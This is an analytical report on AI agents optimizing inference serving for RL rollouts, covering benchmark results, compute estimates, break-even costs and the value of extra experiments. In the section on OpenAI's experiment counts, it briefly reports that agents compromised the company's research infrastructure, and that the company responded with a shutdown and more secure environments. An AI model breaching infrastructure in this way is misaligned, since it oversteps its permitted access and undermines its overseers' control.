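Agents on InferenceBench tended to stop exploring early, trying far fewer techniques than they mentioned. Quantization came up in 96% of the transcripts and speculative decoding in 84%, but the median run launched only one non-default configuration in two hours. One Claude Opus 4.5 run had a working server after 28 minutes and spent most of the last 90 minutes repeating checks and plans. The model's overall score was 3.37 with two hours and 3.24 with eight. Some older open models didn't start properly. On ISO-Bench, MiniMax-M2.1 wrote 2,412 times that it needed to use its tools but never used one.

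Other agents found a good configuration but did not keep it. Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored 7.77 instead of 3.89 if each run had ended with the best valid server the agent had measured. Automatically saving the fastest valid version could prevent much of this loss.

Better instructions also improved results. Yeon and colleagues told agents to measure a baseline, change one thing at a time, record each result and keep the last 15 minutes for checking. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 2.25 to 8.61, higher than any agent scored under the standard instructions, and its valid runs rose from 5 to 11 out of 12. GPT-5.4's score rose much less, from 5.08 to 5.51.

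A failed attempt would also hurt a research group less than it hurts these scores, because the group could go back to its existing engine instead of plain PyTorch. The group could also run several attempts and keep the best. Sonnet 4.6 would score 10.69 overall if only its best valid submission out of three counted in each scenario. That is close to SMAC's average of 11.53, but it takes three times as many attempts. Errors that the group's own tests miss are more dangerous than failed attempts, because the group would keep the faulty engine.

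### Older and newer models

ServerBench gave both model versions in each pair the same tasks, tools and time limit, so they can be compared directly. The figures in the table are in dollars per dollar.

| Served model | Best engine | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT 6 Sol | GPT 6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma E4B | 0.61 | 1.15 | 2.47 | 0.55 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.62 | 1.16 | 4.40 | 1.11 | 2.84 |
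| Qwen3.8 27B, 4-bit | 1.47 | 0.62 | 2.64 | 0.26 | 0.98 |

The newer version scored 2.1 to 4.3 times as high as the older one in all six comparisons. The exact ratios are uncertain because the waiting limits exaggerate differences in speed and each entry is the best of one or two attempts. But the two older models together beat the best engine on only one of six tasks, while the newer ones did so on five.

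InferenceBench shows no such steady progress among earlier models. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 scored 3.37, 3.89 and 2.25, and GPT-5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 scored 3.82, 5.08 and 4.22. Opus 4.7 improved greatly with better instructions, which suggests that these scores depend as much on delivering a valid server as on optimization skill.

Neither benchmark shows whether the newest agents can beat a settings search. Yeon and colleagues ran the search but tested no model newer than GPT-5.5, while Zhong and colleagues tested newer models without a search. Opus 5.5 could plausibly beat a search on ServerBench, because a search only adjusts an existing engine's settings and can't write new code. The best servers there combined new scheduling, speculation and cache storage. An engine tuned by a search would still be a harder baseline than the one in the table.

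### What the tests leave out

None of the four benchmarks reports how an agent's work changed the speed of an RL run. InferenceBench and ServerBench come closest because they measure whole servers, but they differ from RL in several ways.

The first difference is that the served model's weights never change in these tests, so an agent can quantize them, compile code and warm up the server before the measurement starts. In RL, the weights change at every step, and the system has to repeat any preparation that depends on them. Suppose generation takes 100 seconds per step and an agent makes it 1.5 times as fast, but the new engine needs 20 seconds to prepare each set of weights. Generation and preparation together then take about 87 seconds, so the speedup is only 1.15.

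Neither benchmark checks whether the server's token probabilities agree with a learner's. InferenceBench allows 8-bit weights if the server keeps 95% of the original accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions. As with VibeServe's accuracy tests, passing doesn't rule out a training-inference mismatch. ServerBench doesn't let agents reduce precision, which makes its gains easier to carry over to RL. ServerBench does check the probabilities of up to 16 suspicious continuations, but with a tolerance of 4.0 in log-probability, or a factor of about 55. That is tight enough to catch invented text, but far too loose to detect errors as small as the average gap of 0.0068 in Zhang's 8-bit runs.

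Rollouts also have to end when the model ends its answer. Stopping too late wastes GPU time on every rollout, and stopping too early can turn a correct solution into a failure. Both benchmarks fix answer length in their speed tests. ServerBench checks natural stopping separately, but the agent was recorded checking it under load or with long contexts in only 5 of the 33 entries.

Finally, the tests are short and small. ServerBench's final measurement lasts 30 minutes on one or two GPUs. A server that crashes once a day on average would have about a 98% chance of finishing it without a crash. A week-long RL run would average seven crashes on each copy of that server, and each crash wastes GPU-hours on the restart and on any rollouts it destroys.

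## How many more experiments would these AI-made gains allow on a fixed cluster?

OpenAI's kernel gain would allow about 15–19% more RL runs if all of it carried over from serving customers to generating rollouts. Adding the improved drafter could raise this to 25–32%. If only half of each gain carried over, the two together would allow 12–15% more runs. These figures are estimates because OpenAI doesn't report how many RL runs it completed before and after the work. The optimization also uses GPU time, which matters much more on a small cluster than on a large one.

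### From customer traffic to rollouts

Many RL systems generate rollouts with the same software that serves customers, so an RL run can use a faster engine with little new code. The slime framework, for example, runs SGLang as an ordinary server and passes its settings straight through, which makes all of SGLang's optimizations available during RL (LMSYS, 2025). The slime documentation lists the GLM models from 4.5 to 5.2 among those trained with the framework. According to NVIDIA, Cognition used Dynamo to route requests while training its SWE-1.7 model.

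OpenAI's serving improvements may not speed up rollouts by the same amount. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that serving optimizations don't transfer to rollouts unchanged. Changing weights, large batches, long tails and the need for exact token probabilities affect some of OpenAI's improvements much more than others.

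Kernel speedups should carry over best, because a matrix multiplication takes about as long with new weights as with old ones. But engineers usually tune kernels for particular batch sizes and text lengths, so a kernel tuned for customer traffic may provide a smaller speedup on several hundred long rollouts.

OpenAI's 20% describes the cost of serving as a whole, whereas speedups of single kernels shrink a lot in a complete system. In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested five kernel-writing agents against the kernels that production software already uses. The agents' kernels were 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast in isolation, but they made complete models at most 1.25 times as fast. Only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes.

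The need for exact probabilities could reduce the gain from faster kernels. A faster kernel often adds numbers in a different order, and the small rounding differences can change which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses. In *FlashNext-RL*, Yao and He (2026) trained a 125-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on software engineering tasks, using vLLM to generate the rollouts. In their offline tests, such routing differences explained about 96% of the mismatch between training and inference, even though both used 16 bits.

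Their remedy was to have the engine record which experts it used and the learner reuse them. The record takes 960 bytes per token, or about 126 MB for a rollout of 131,072 tokens. SGLang's *post training integration* page lists another remedy, a deterministic mode that makes the engine's probabilities match the learner's. A new kernel would have to work in that mode, which may rule out some of the fastest designs.

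The drafter is less likely to keep its full gain. Iso and colleagues tested a chat drafter with two models, and it achieved only 36% and 66% of the math drafter's speed gain. A drafter built for OpenAI's customers might lose a similar share of its gain on math rollouts and less on coding tasks that resemble customers' requests.

Yao and He left their drafter unchanged during RL. It yielded about 2.85 tokens per pass on recorded rollouts, but 2.55 during steps 5 to 15 of the live run. They don't explain the difference, which might come from the tasks or the load. They warn that acceptance could fall further during a long run.

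RL allows more flexible load balancing because no single request has a strict time limit. *Seer* (2025), for example, describes a system that cuts rollouts into chunks and moves them between engines. OpenAI's methods for spotting uneven load within a cluster could still help, but the estimate can't include them because the company gives no separate figure for them.

Cache reuse mainly helps agentic rollouts. In the deployment that *Scheduling Mixed RL Rollouts Beyond Prefix Locality* (2026) describes, these rollouts had long inputs and short outputs. OpenAI's agent software only adds text at the end of a history and lists tools in a fixed order, so the cached beginning stays usable. An agentic RL run with the same software would benefit too.

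Large batches and new weights reduce that benefit. In tests of *WAR* (2026), a scheduler for agentic rollouts, the engines found 94% of the reusable text in the cache at a batch size of 4, but only about half at a batch size of 64, even with scheduling designed to protect the cache. New weights make existing cache entries out of date. The engine in the *Beam Model Technical Report* keeps these entries until the end of the current turn, and until then combines new weights with results from old ones. Yao and He still measured a hit rate of 85%, partly because they stop admitting rollouts to an engine when its cache is 65% full.

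OpenAI's engine settings are the least likely to carry over, because they fit particular kinds of customer traffic. Yao and He replayed recorded rollouts with each copy of the model spread over two, four or eight GPUs. The table gives output tokens per second per GPU.

| Rollouts in progress per GPU | 2 GPUs per copy | 4 GPUs per copy | 8 GPUs per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 985 | 814 | Not tested |
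| 17.5 | 840 | 943 | 658 |
| 26 | 771 | 1,091 | 567 |
| 35 | 783 | 788 | 530 |

Two GPUs per copy were best at light load, but at 26 rollouts per GPU, four produced 42% more tokens than two. A setting can also work until the first weight update and then fail. With 92% of GPU memory assigned to the engine, all six engines crashed at the first update because the incoming weights needed a 4.83 GiB buffer and only 3.3 GiB was free. Lowering the setting to 86% fixed this. An AI system should still be able to search for rollout settings when the ones it found for customers don't carry over, but it has to repeat the search on rollouts that include weight updates.

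### An estimate of the extra runs

OpenAI's 20% cut in serving cost corresponds to a generation speedup $k$ of 1.25. With a generation share of 65%, the formula for end-to-end speedup gives

$$\frac{1}{(1-0.65) + 0.65/1.25} = \frac{1}{0.87} \approx 1.15$$

which is 15% more runs. If the drafter's gain is separate, $k$ is about 1.44.

The table also includes a generation share of 50% because Gholipour and colleagues found that generation took 49% and 58% of step time in their runs on recorded production requests.

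| Gain that carries over to rollouts | $k$ | Extra runs, 50% share | Extra runs, 65% share | Extra runs, 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the kernel gain | 1.11 | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| All of the kernel gain | 1.25 | 11% | 15% | 19% |
| Half of the kernel and drafter gains | 1.19 | 9% | 12% | 15% |
| All of both gains, with no overlap | 1.44 | 18% | 25% | 32% |

(This is the reference's own arithmetic from OpenAI's two figures. "Half" means a 10% cut in cost and a 7.5% gain from the drafter.)

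The cluster that completes 24 runs a month would complete about 28 or 29 with the full kernel gain, and 30 to 32 with both gains together. With half of the kernel gain, it would complete about 26, or two extra runs a month.

The last row holds only if the customers' drafter suits the rollouts, the kernels are as useful on long batches, and the two figures do not count the same saving twice. A result between 10% and 20% is more plausible for a run that spends most of its time generating text, although OpenAI's account does not rule out a higher or lower one.

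Agentic runs should gain less because faster kernels don't shorten tool calls. If rollouts take 80% of a step and tool calls take 30% of rollout time, the full kernel gain allows 13% more runs instead of 19%. In the live run by Yao and He, only about 77 of the 112 rollouts on each engine were generating text at any moment. Each GPU produced about 710 tokens a second, compared with 1,091 in the replay at similar load. Tool waits contributed to that gap, but the measurements don't show how much.

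The estimate also assumes that the laboratory has the improved software. A laboratory that uses public engines doesn't get OpenAI's private kernels and would have to run its own optimization. Oliaro and colleagues' best end-to-end result, 1.25×, happens to equal the $k$ used here, so for such a laboratory the full kernel gain is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

### Costs that the estimate leaves out

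Agents occupy GPUs while testing many versions of each kernel. Existing systems reserve one GPU for each kernel because other work on the same GPU would distort the timings (*SpecGen*, 2026). In tests by Oliaro and colleagues, a single agent spent up to 2,500 hours on 133 tasks, or about 19 hours per task.

Model fees can be small by comparison. *KernelFoundry* (2026) reports a cost per kernel of $5.74 with an older OpenAI model and $17.34 with GPT-5.4, with each figure covering 160 attempts. In *FlashRT* (2026), building a complete serving system for one application cost $75 to $167 in fees, plus the cost of the GPUs that the agent kept reserved throughout.

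Someone then has to check the result. Oliaro and colleagues found that 37% of the agents' winning layers broke when combined with the same agents' lower-level kernels, so testing each part separately isn't enough. According to QCon San Francisco's talk announcement *Efficient GPU Agents* (2026), the serving company Parasail copies live traffic to the old and new versions, releases the new one gradually, can roll back automatically, and keeps a person involved. An RL group could replay recorded rollouts instead of copying traffic, but it would also need some complete training runs, because a small error in the probabilities may only show up in the final model.

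The work also goes out of date. A new model can have layers of different sizes, and new GPUs can make an old kernel pointless. Yao and He's model has experts with an unusual width of 640. When each expert was split across four GPUs, vLLM padded the pieces, which raised the memory for experts from 56 to 90 GiB per GPU, so Yao and He kept each expert whole. That choice might not suit the next model. Groups that use public engines through a framework like slime get upstream improvements with little effort, but they have to adapt their private changes to each new version.

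Failed runs don't change the percentage gain if they are equally common before and after the optimization. But Zhang and colleagues point out that an RL run can continue for a long time without reliable improvement, so an error in a new engine may waste an entire run. If the failure rate rose from 10% to 15%, a 15% gain in completed runs would become a gain of about 9% in successful runs, and at a failure rate of 22% there would be no gain.

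### Breaking even on a small and a large cluster

Suppose an agent optimizes 50 kernels. Testing each kernel reserves one GPU for about 19 hours, so testing all 50 takes roughly 1,000 GPU-hours. Model fees are $1,000, which would rent another 500 GPU-hours at $2 each. Checking the final quality takes two complete RL runs of 480 GPU-hours each, which adds 960. The total is equivalent to 2,460 GPU-hours, not counting engineers' pay.

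With a 65% generation share, the full kernel gain cuts each 480-GPU-hour run by 13%, or about 62 GPU-hours. The campaign breaks even after 40 runs, or after 79 with half the gain. The next table converts these run counts into time for clusters that do only such runs.

| | 16 GPUs | 1,600 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours available per month | 11,520 | 1,152,000 |
| GPU-hours saved per month, full kernel gain | 1,498 | 149,760 |
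| Time to break even, full kernel gain | 49 days | 12 hours |
| Time to break even, half the kernel gain | 99 days | 24 hours |
| Net change in runs if the software is useful for 1 month | −10% | +15% |
| Net change in runs if the software is useful for 3 months | +7% | +15% |

(The inputs are illustrative. The last two rows use the full kernel gain and count the whole cost of the campaign.)

The small cluster loses experiments if it changes models every month. It does worse if some campaigns fail, as about a third of attempts did in the two benchmarks that required a complete server. One failure for every two successes would raise the average cost per success by up to half and move the break-even point from 49 days to as many as 74. A small group should probably try a settings search first or reuse published kernels.

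The large cluster has far more room for error, but its campaigns may also use more GPU-hours. If each copy of the model needed 64 GPUs and every test used a full copy, the same testing would take 64,000 GPU-hours, which the savings would offset in about 13 days. The advantage of size comes from applying one improvement to many runs, so it would be smaller for a laboratory that divides its cluster among many different models.

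### How much of the gain belongs to AI?

Engineers would have found some of these improvements without AI, so AI's contribution is only the gain beyond what they would have achieved anyway. No study yet appears to measure that additional gain for RL rollouts.

How much sooner AI delivers a gain than engineers would have can change the answer a lot. Suppose an agent delivers the full kernel gain after one month, and engineers would have achieved it after six. Over a year, the cluster, which starts at 24 runs a month, completes about 328 runs with the agent and 310 with the engineers alone. AI's contribution is 18 runs, or 6%. Measured against the 288 runs the original software would have allowed, the increase is 14%, but that assumes the engineers would have improved nothing all year.

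Assuming that engineers are slow is reasonable for some tasks. SpecGen estimates that an expert needs weeks to write a competitive kernel for each operation and GPU type, so a team could not cover hundreds of combinations quickly. OpenAI says its engineers had relied on rough rules for engine settings because there were too many combinations to test systematically. But a simple search program can also test settings, and in InferenceBench it outperformed the agents. It would therefore be a mistake to credit AI with the whole improvement, even where engineers had no time to tune by hand.

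Engineers may also use the time they save to find other improvements, which would make AI's contribution larger than the direct comparison suggests.

### A test that would measure the effect

A direct test would run the same set of RL experiments on the same cluster with three versions of the software: the original, one optimized by agents, and one optimized by an expert team. Agents and experts would get equal calendar time and GPU-hours, the same starting code, and recorded rollouts from early and late in training. Neither group would see the final training problems.

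The original software must already be fast, because a weak baseline inflates the measured gain. Gholipour and colleagues cite StreamRL, which was 1.12 to 2.12 times as fast as veRL but only 1.06 to 1.41 times as fast as a baseline its developers built. Starting from a current engine release, with its settings tuned by an ordinary search program on actual rollouts, would prevent agents from getting credit for correcting poor defaults.

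The main measurement would be the GPU-hours each run needs to reach a fixed score on separate test problems, as Gholipour and colleagues recommend. Only 12 of the 80 methods they compared have reported gains in both speed and learning efficiency. They also recommend plotting the GPU-hours needed for a range of target scores, since a method that leads early in training can fall behind later. The total would include all GPU-hours used by runs that crash or never reach the target.

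Twelve runs per version would be a reasonable start. They would cover every combination of two rewards, two learning rates and three independent optimization campaigns, with a different seed for each campaign. Repeating the campaigns matters because results can vary widely, as they did in Amazon's three attempts on one training recipe.

If GPU-hours varied by about 10% from run to run, the difference between two averages of 12 runs would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Twelve runs per version would be enough to detect a 13% saving over the original software, but detecting a 5% difference between agents and experts would take about 32. Variation between campaigns would raise both the standard error and the number of runs needed.

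Alongside the cost, the organizers should record the acceptance length and the training-inference mismatch at several points in each run to help explain why any gains fade. They should report campaign costs separately for agents and experts, because agents that produce slower software could still be the better choice for a small cluster if they cost much less.

At 480 GPU-hours per run, the 36 runs would take at most 17,280 GPU-hours, not counting the campaigns themselves. That is 45 days on 16 GPUs, or about 11 hours on 1,600.

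## Is the freed compute spent on more experiments?

Groups probably spend only part of the freed compute on more experiments. A group that needs fewer GPU-hours per run can start more runs, but it can also make each run larger, serve more customers or give the GPU time to the AI agents that help with its research. OpenAI's figures suggest that research teams can find a new use for free GPUs within about a week, but the figures don't show how many experiments more efficient rollouts have added. Even if a group uses all the freed compute for more runs, its research output probably grows more slowly than its number of experiments.

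### What the savings could buy

The 16-GPU cluster in the earlier example completes 24 runs a month. OpenAI's full kernel gain would free about 1,500 of its 11,520 GPU-hours.

| Use | What 1,500 GPU-hours a month would buy |
|---|---|
| More runs | Between three and four |
| More seeds | A fourth seed for most of one 12-run comparison |
| More rollouts | Nine per problem instead of eight, in all 24 runs |
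| Longer rollouts | Up to 15% more tokens each, in all 24 runs |
| A larger model | About 9 billion parameters instead of 8 billion |
| Customer traffic | $3,000 of GPU time at $2 an hour |
| Research agents | $3,000 of API fees, if the group rents out the GPUs |

(This is the reference's own arithmetic. It assumes that a run's compute grows in proportion to the number of rollouts, their length and the size of the model. Longer rollouts actually cost somewhat more than that because of their KV caches.)

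Experiment capacity counts runs of a fixed design, so freed compute adds to it only when spent on extra runs or extra seeds. Extra seeds don't answer a new question, but going from three to four lowers the standard error of an average by 13%. That may be worth more than testing another variant if the current results are too noisy to trust.

### Why a larger budget can favor larger runs

Experimental evidence supports spending a larger budget on more rollouts per problem. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) split a single run's fixed rollout budget among problems per update, rollouts per problem and number of updates. They are a different group from those behind SpecActor and the Berkeley searches. The project used about 120,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s and covered three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

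In one set of runs, the team kept the number of problems per update at 32 and varied $n$, the number of rollouts per problem, from 8 upwards. Runs with few rollouts per problem improved quickly and then leveled off, while runs with many needed more compute to start improving but kept improving for longer. The best $n$ therefore rose with the budget, up to a limit. On the easier problems, the team tested up to 2,048 rollouts per problem, but 512 gave the best results at the largest budgets. On hard problems the limit was lower.

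On hard problems, extra rollouts make it less likely that every rollout in a group fails. If the policy solves a problem one time in a hundred, this happens in 92% of groups of eight, 53% of groups of 64 and less than 1% of groups of 512. On easier problems, the extra rollouts mainly made the model more reliable at what it could already do.

A team whose compute budget grows fourfold could do four times as many runs of the old size, or the same number of runs with 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight. Cheng and colleagues compared ways of dividing compute within one run, so their results can't show which choice would teach researchers more. But a team that wants the best possible final model has a reason to enlarge its runs, because training with few rollouts per problem would stop improving the model at some point. A team that is comparing methods can keep its runs small as long as the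 same method performs best at both sizes.

A 15% gain is too small to change this decision much. The study's values of $n$ differ by a factor of up to 256, so its results matter mostly for a laboratory whose compute budget grows severalfold through new hardware and better software together.

### OpenAI's experiment counts

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI says its available compute has also grown significantly since 2025, and it doesn't give an absolute number of experiments.

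Without more detail, nobody outside the company can work out how much of the increase came from efficiency. The number of experiments per person equals the compute per person divided by the compute per experiment. If compute per person doubled and experiments per person rose 2.3-fold, the average experiment would use 13% less compute, which matches the saving from the full kernel gain. But the same numbers would result if the software had stayed the same and researchers had chosen smaller experiments. Agents could also raise the count by writing the code for experiments that researchers previously had no time to set up.

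The count is probably a poor guide to large RL runs, because it reached its record in a month when security restrictions limited RL work on Astra, the company's newest class of models.

Those restrictions produced some of the best public evidence on what happens to freed GPUs. On August 7, OpenAI required Astra models to run in more secure research environments. Over the following week, the GPU allocation for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra had about a quarter of the GPUs in the RL workloads OpenAI analyzed, and that the total allocation for those workloads fell by only about 2%. Researchers also told OpenAI that they had found other uses for the compute.

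Earlier, on July 20, OpenAI had temporarily shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. That time, RL training compute fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the stricter environment. Other RL projects presumably couldn't take over the GPUs because they depended on the same service. So research teams can use free compute quickly, but only if they have other work ready to run.

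Compute saved through efficiency gains should be at least as easy to reuse, because the project that saves it can keep its GPUs and start another run. But OpenAI's figures measure GPU allocation, not the number of experiments, so the other teams may have used their extra GPUs for a few larger runs. The figures also cover only RL workloads, so they don't measure how the company divides its compute between research and customers.

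### The agents' own bill

The agents that help with research need GPUs too. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure. For every workday of human labor, the organization used 3.1 workdays of agent time.

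At $2 per GPU-hour, $600 a day would rent 300 GPU-hours, more than half of a 480-GPU-hour run. OpenAI gives up less than this, since API prices normally cover more than the GPUs. On the 1,600-GPU cluster from the earlier example, the full kernel gain frees about 150,000 GPU-hours a month, worth $300,000. Twenty-four researchers with median use would spend that much on agents, at API prices, in a month of 21 working days.

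OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. If it went from 0.1% to 10%, the agents' additional use would be about three quarters of the 13% that the full kernel gain saves on an RL run. If it went from 0.01% to 1%, the additional use would hardly matter. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what laboratories spend on inference for research. With faster kernels, the agents also need less compute, which may lead researchers to use them more.

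An Amazon project gives a fuller account of what was spent. In *LLMZERO*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tuned GRPO training for a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks. Their system, LLMZero, follows a fixed workflow in which a language model studies the training curves, proposes new settings and chooses a checkpoint to continue from. They compared it with a random search over the settings and with a general-purpose agent, built on Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, that planned its own work.

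| | General-purpose agent | LLMZero | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| API fees per task | $635–1,146 | $8–15 | None |
| GPU-hours per task | 488–709 | 4,159–10,013 | 4,543–16,846 |
| Chemistry score | 37.0% | 40.5% | 39.4% |
| Biomedical score | 40.2% | 42.6% | 37.6% |
| Music theory score | 80.0% | 82.2% | 74.4% |
| General science score | 56.6% | 58.5% | 55.8% |

(The GPU-hours for random search are a range that also includes a grid search.)

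The GPU-hours cover the training runs that each method launched, not the computing behind the language model itself. At $2 per GPU-hour, the general-purpose agent's training runs would cost about $980 to $1,420 per task, roughly as much as its API fees. Those fees limited it to six to nine runs per task, while LLMZero could make up to 16. The agent was expensive because it kept its entire history in context for every decision. A group could therefore save more by simplifying its agent's workflow than by making its rollouts slightly faster.

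LLMZero also reduces the compute used by bad experiments. Every 15 minutes, a language model compares the current run with the best one so far and either stops it or lets it continue. It stopped 62% of the runs early, and Fang and colleagues estimate that this reduced GPU use by 40–60%. Even a 40% reduction is about three times the saving from the full kernel gain. The stopped runs don't count towards experiment capacity because they never finish, but each one may still have provided the information it was run to get.

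Early stopping can end some of the best runs if it judges them too soon. *IsoCompute Playbook* shows that runs with many rollouts per problem improve slowly at first relative to the compute they use, but can end up ahead.

### What is an extra experiment worth?

Some researchers think experiments are the main limit on AI progress. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers at leading AI companies considered a company with 30 AI copies of each employee, all working at 30 times human speed, which would give it 900 times its usual research labor. Most of them said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of runs waiting for compute. The researchers guessed that overall progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast.

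The interviews took place in March 2024 with a small and unrepresentative sample of five people from the interviewers' own professional networks. Their answers also varied with the size of the experiment. The time needed to write code usually limits small experiments, so AI labor could multiply their number. Large experiments depend more on compute, and small ones can't always replace them. One researcher noted that RL from human feedback might not have improved GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-4.

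Tom Davidson disputes that compute is such a firm limit in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note. He argues that labor can partly substitute for compute, since better researchers design more informative experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop them early. He adds that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same GPUs can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.

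The Amazon results support the first part of his argument on a small scale. The general-purpose agent beat random search on three of the four tasks with less than a sixth of the GPU-hours, so careful choices replaced a lot of compute. But tuning the settings of a known algorithm is an easy case, and the results offer little evidence about how to find a new algorithm without large experiments.

A skeptic could object that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs matter. If these each use 1% of a laboratory's compute, for example, the laboratory can run only 100 at a time, and faster rollouts would make each experiment larger without adding to their number. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller runs. He also points out that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments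 the world can run fell because the largest runs grew faster than the supply of compute. More efficient rollouts allow more experiments near the size of a laboratory's largest run if the laboratory keeps that run the same size, but they may not if it uses the freed compute to enlarge the run.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a way to measure the value of experiments. Its model treats human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute as separate inputs to research effort. If an extra dollar spent on GPUs produced more research than an extra dollar spent on salaries, a laboratory would move money to GPUs until both produced the same amount. At that point, each input's *elasticity*, the percentage by which output rises when the input grows by 1%, equals its share of spending.

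Cunningham and colleagues don't give an elasticity for experimental compute, but they cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models goes to researchers' salaries. If all the rest paid for experiments, the elasticity would be two thirds, and 25% more experiments would give

$$1.25^{2/3} \approx 1.16$$

or 16% more research output. Two thirds is probably somewhat too high, because the rest also pays for final training runs and for the agents' inference. Another estimate they cite puts final runs at 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Removing that 10% lowers the elasticity to about 0.6 and the gain to 14%.

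| Increase in experiments | More output, elasticity of one third | More output, elasticity of two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 10% |
| 25% | 8% | 16% |
| 50% | 14% | 31% |
| 100% | 26% | 59% |

(This is the reference's own arithmetic. It holds the number of researchers and agents fixed and assumes that the elasticity stays constant.)

The interviews are roughly consistent with the higher elasticity. If the elasticity is two thirds for compute and one third for labor, 900 times the labor makes research about 10 times as fast, within the researchers' range of 2 to 20. This is only a weak check because their range is so wide.

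Returns diminish partly because researchers tend to run their most promising experiments first. One interviewee thought that a few experiments account for most of the value. If researchers can identify these in advance, the extra runs from a faster generator will be worth less than the average run. If they can't, an extra run is worth about as much as any other, and the elasticity could be higher than the table assumes.

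The dispute over substitution hardly affects the value of a modest increase in experiments. Davidson discusses a standard economic formula for combining compute $K$ and labor $L$,

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on compute and $\rho$ measures how easily one input replaces the other. When $\rho$ is negative, extra labor alone can't raise output above a ceiling. An estimate from US manufacturing, −0.4, implies that unlimited research labor would make progress only about 6 times as fast if both inputs have equal weight. Davidson thinks a value between −0.2 and 0 is more likely for AI research, which puts the ceiling at 32 times or higher. But with a weight of two thirds on compute, 25% more experiments raise output by about 16% whether $\rho$ is −0.4 or close to 0.

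The difference matters once labor becomes abundant. With ten times the labor and a $\rho$ of −0.4, the same 25% increase would raise output by about 20%, because compute would be the scarcer input. With a $\rho$ close to 0, the gain would still be 16%. If AI agents keep adding research labor faster than laboratories add GPUs, each extra experiment could become more valuable, and so could engineering that reduces the compute each rollout needs.

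That engineering can't keep producing speedups forever, though. Cunningham and colleagues point out that kernels already running at 50% of the hardware's limit can become at most twice as fast.

Faster rollouts also save compute only in experiments that use them. If a laboratory spends all its experimental compute on RL, the full kernel gain lets it run 15% more experiments, which raises research output by about 10% at an elasticity of two thirds. If RL takes half of that compute and the laboratory spreads the savings over all its experiments, it can run 7% more of them, which raises output by about 5%.
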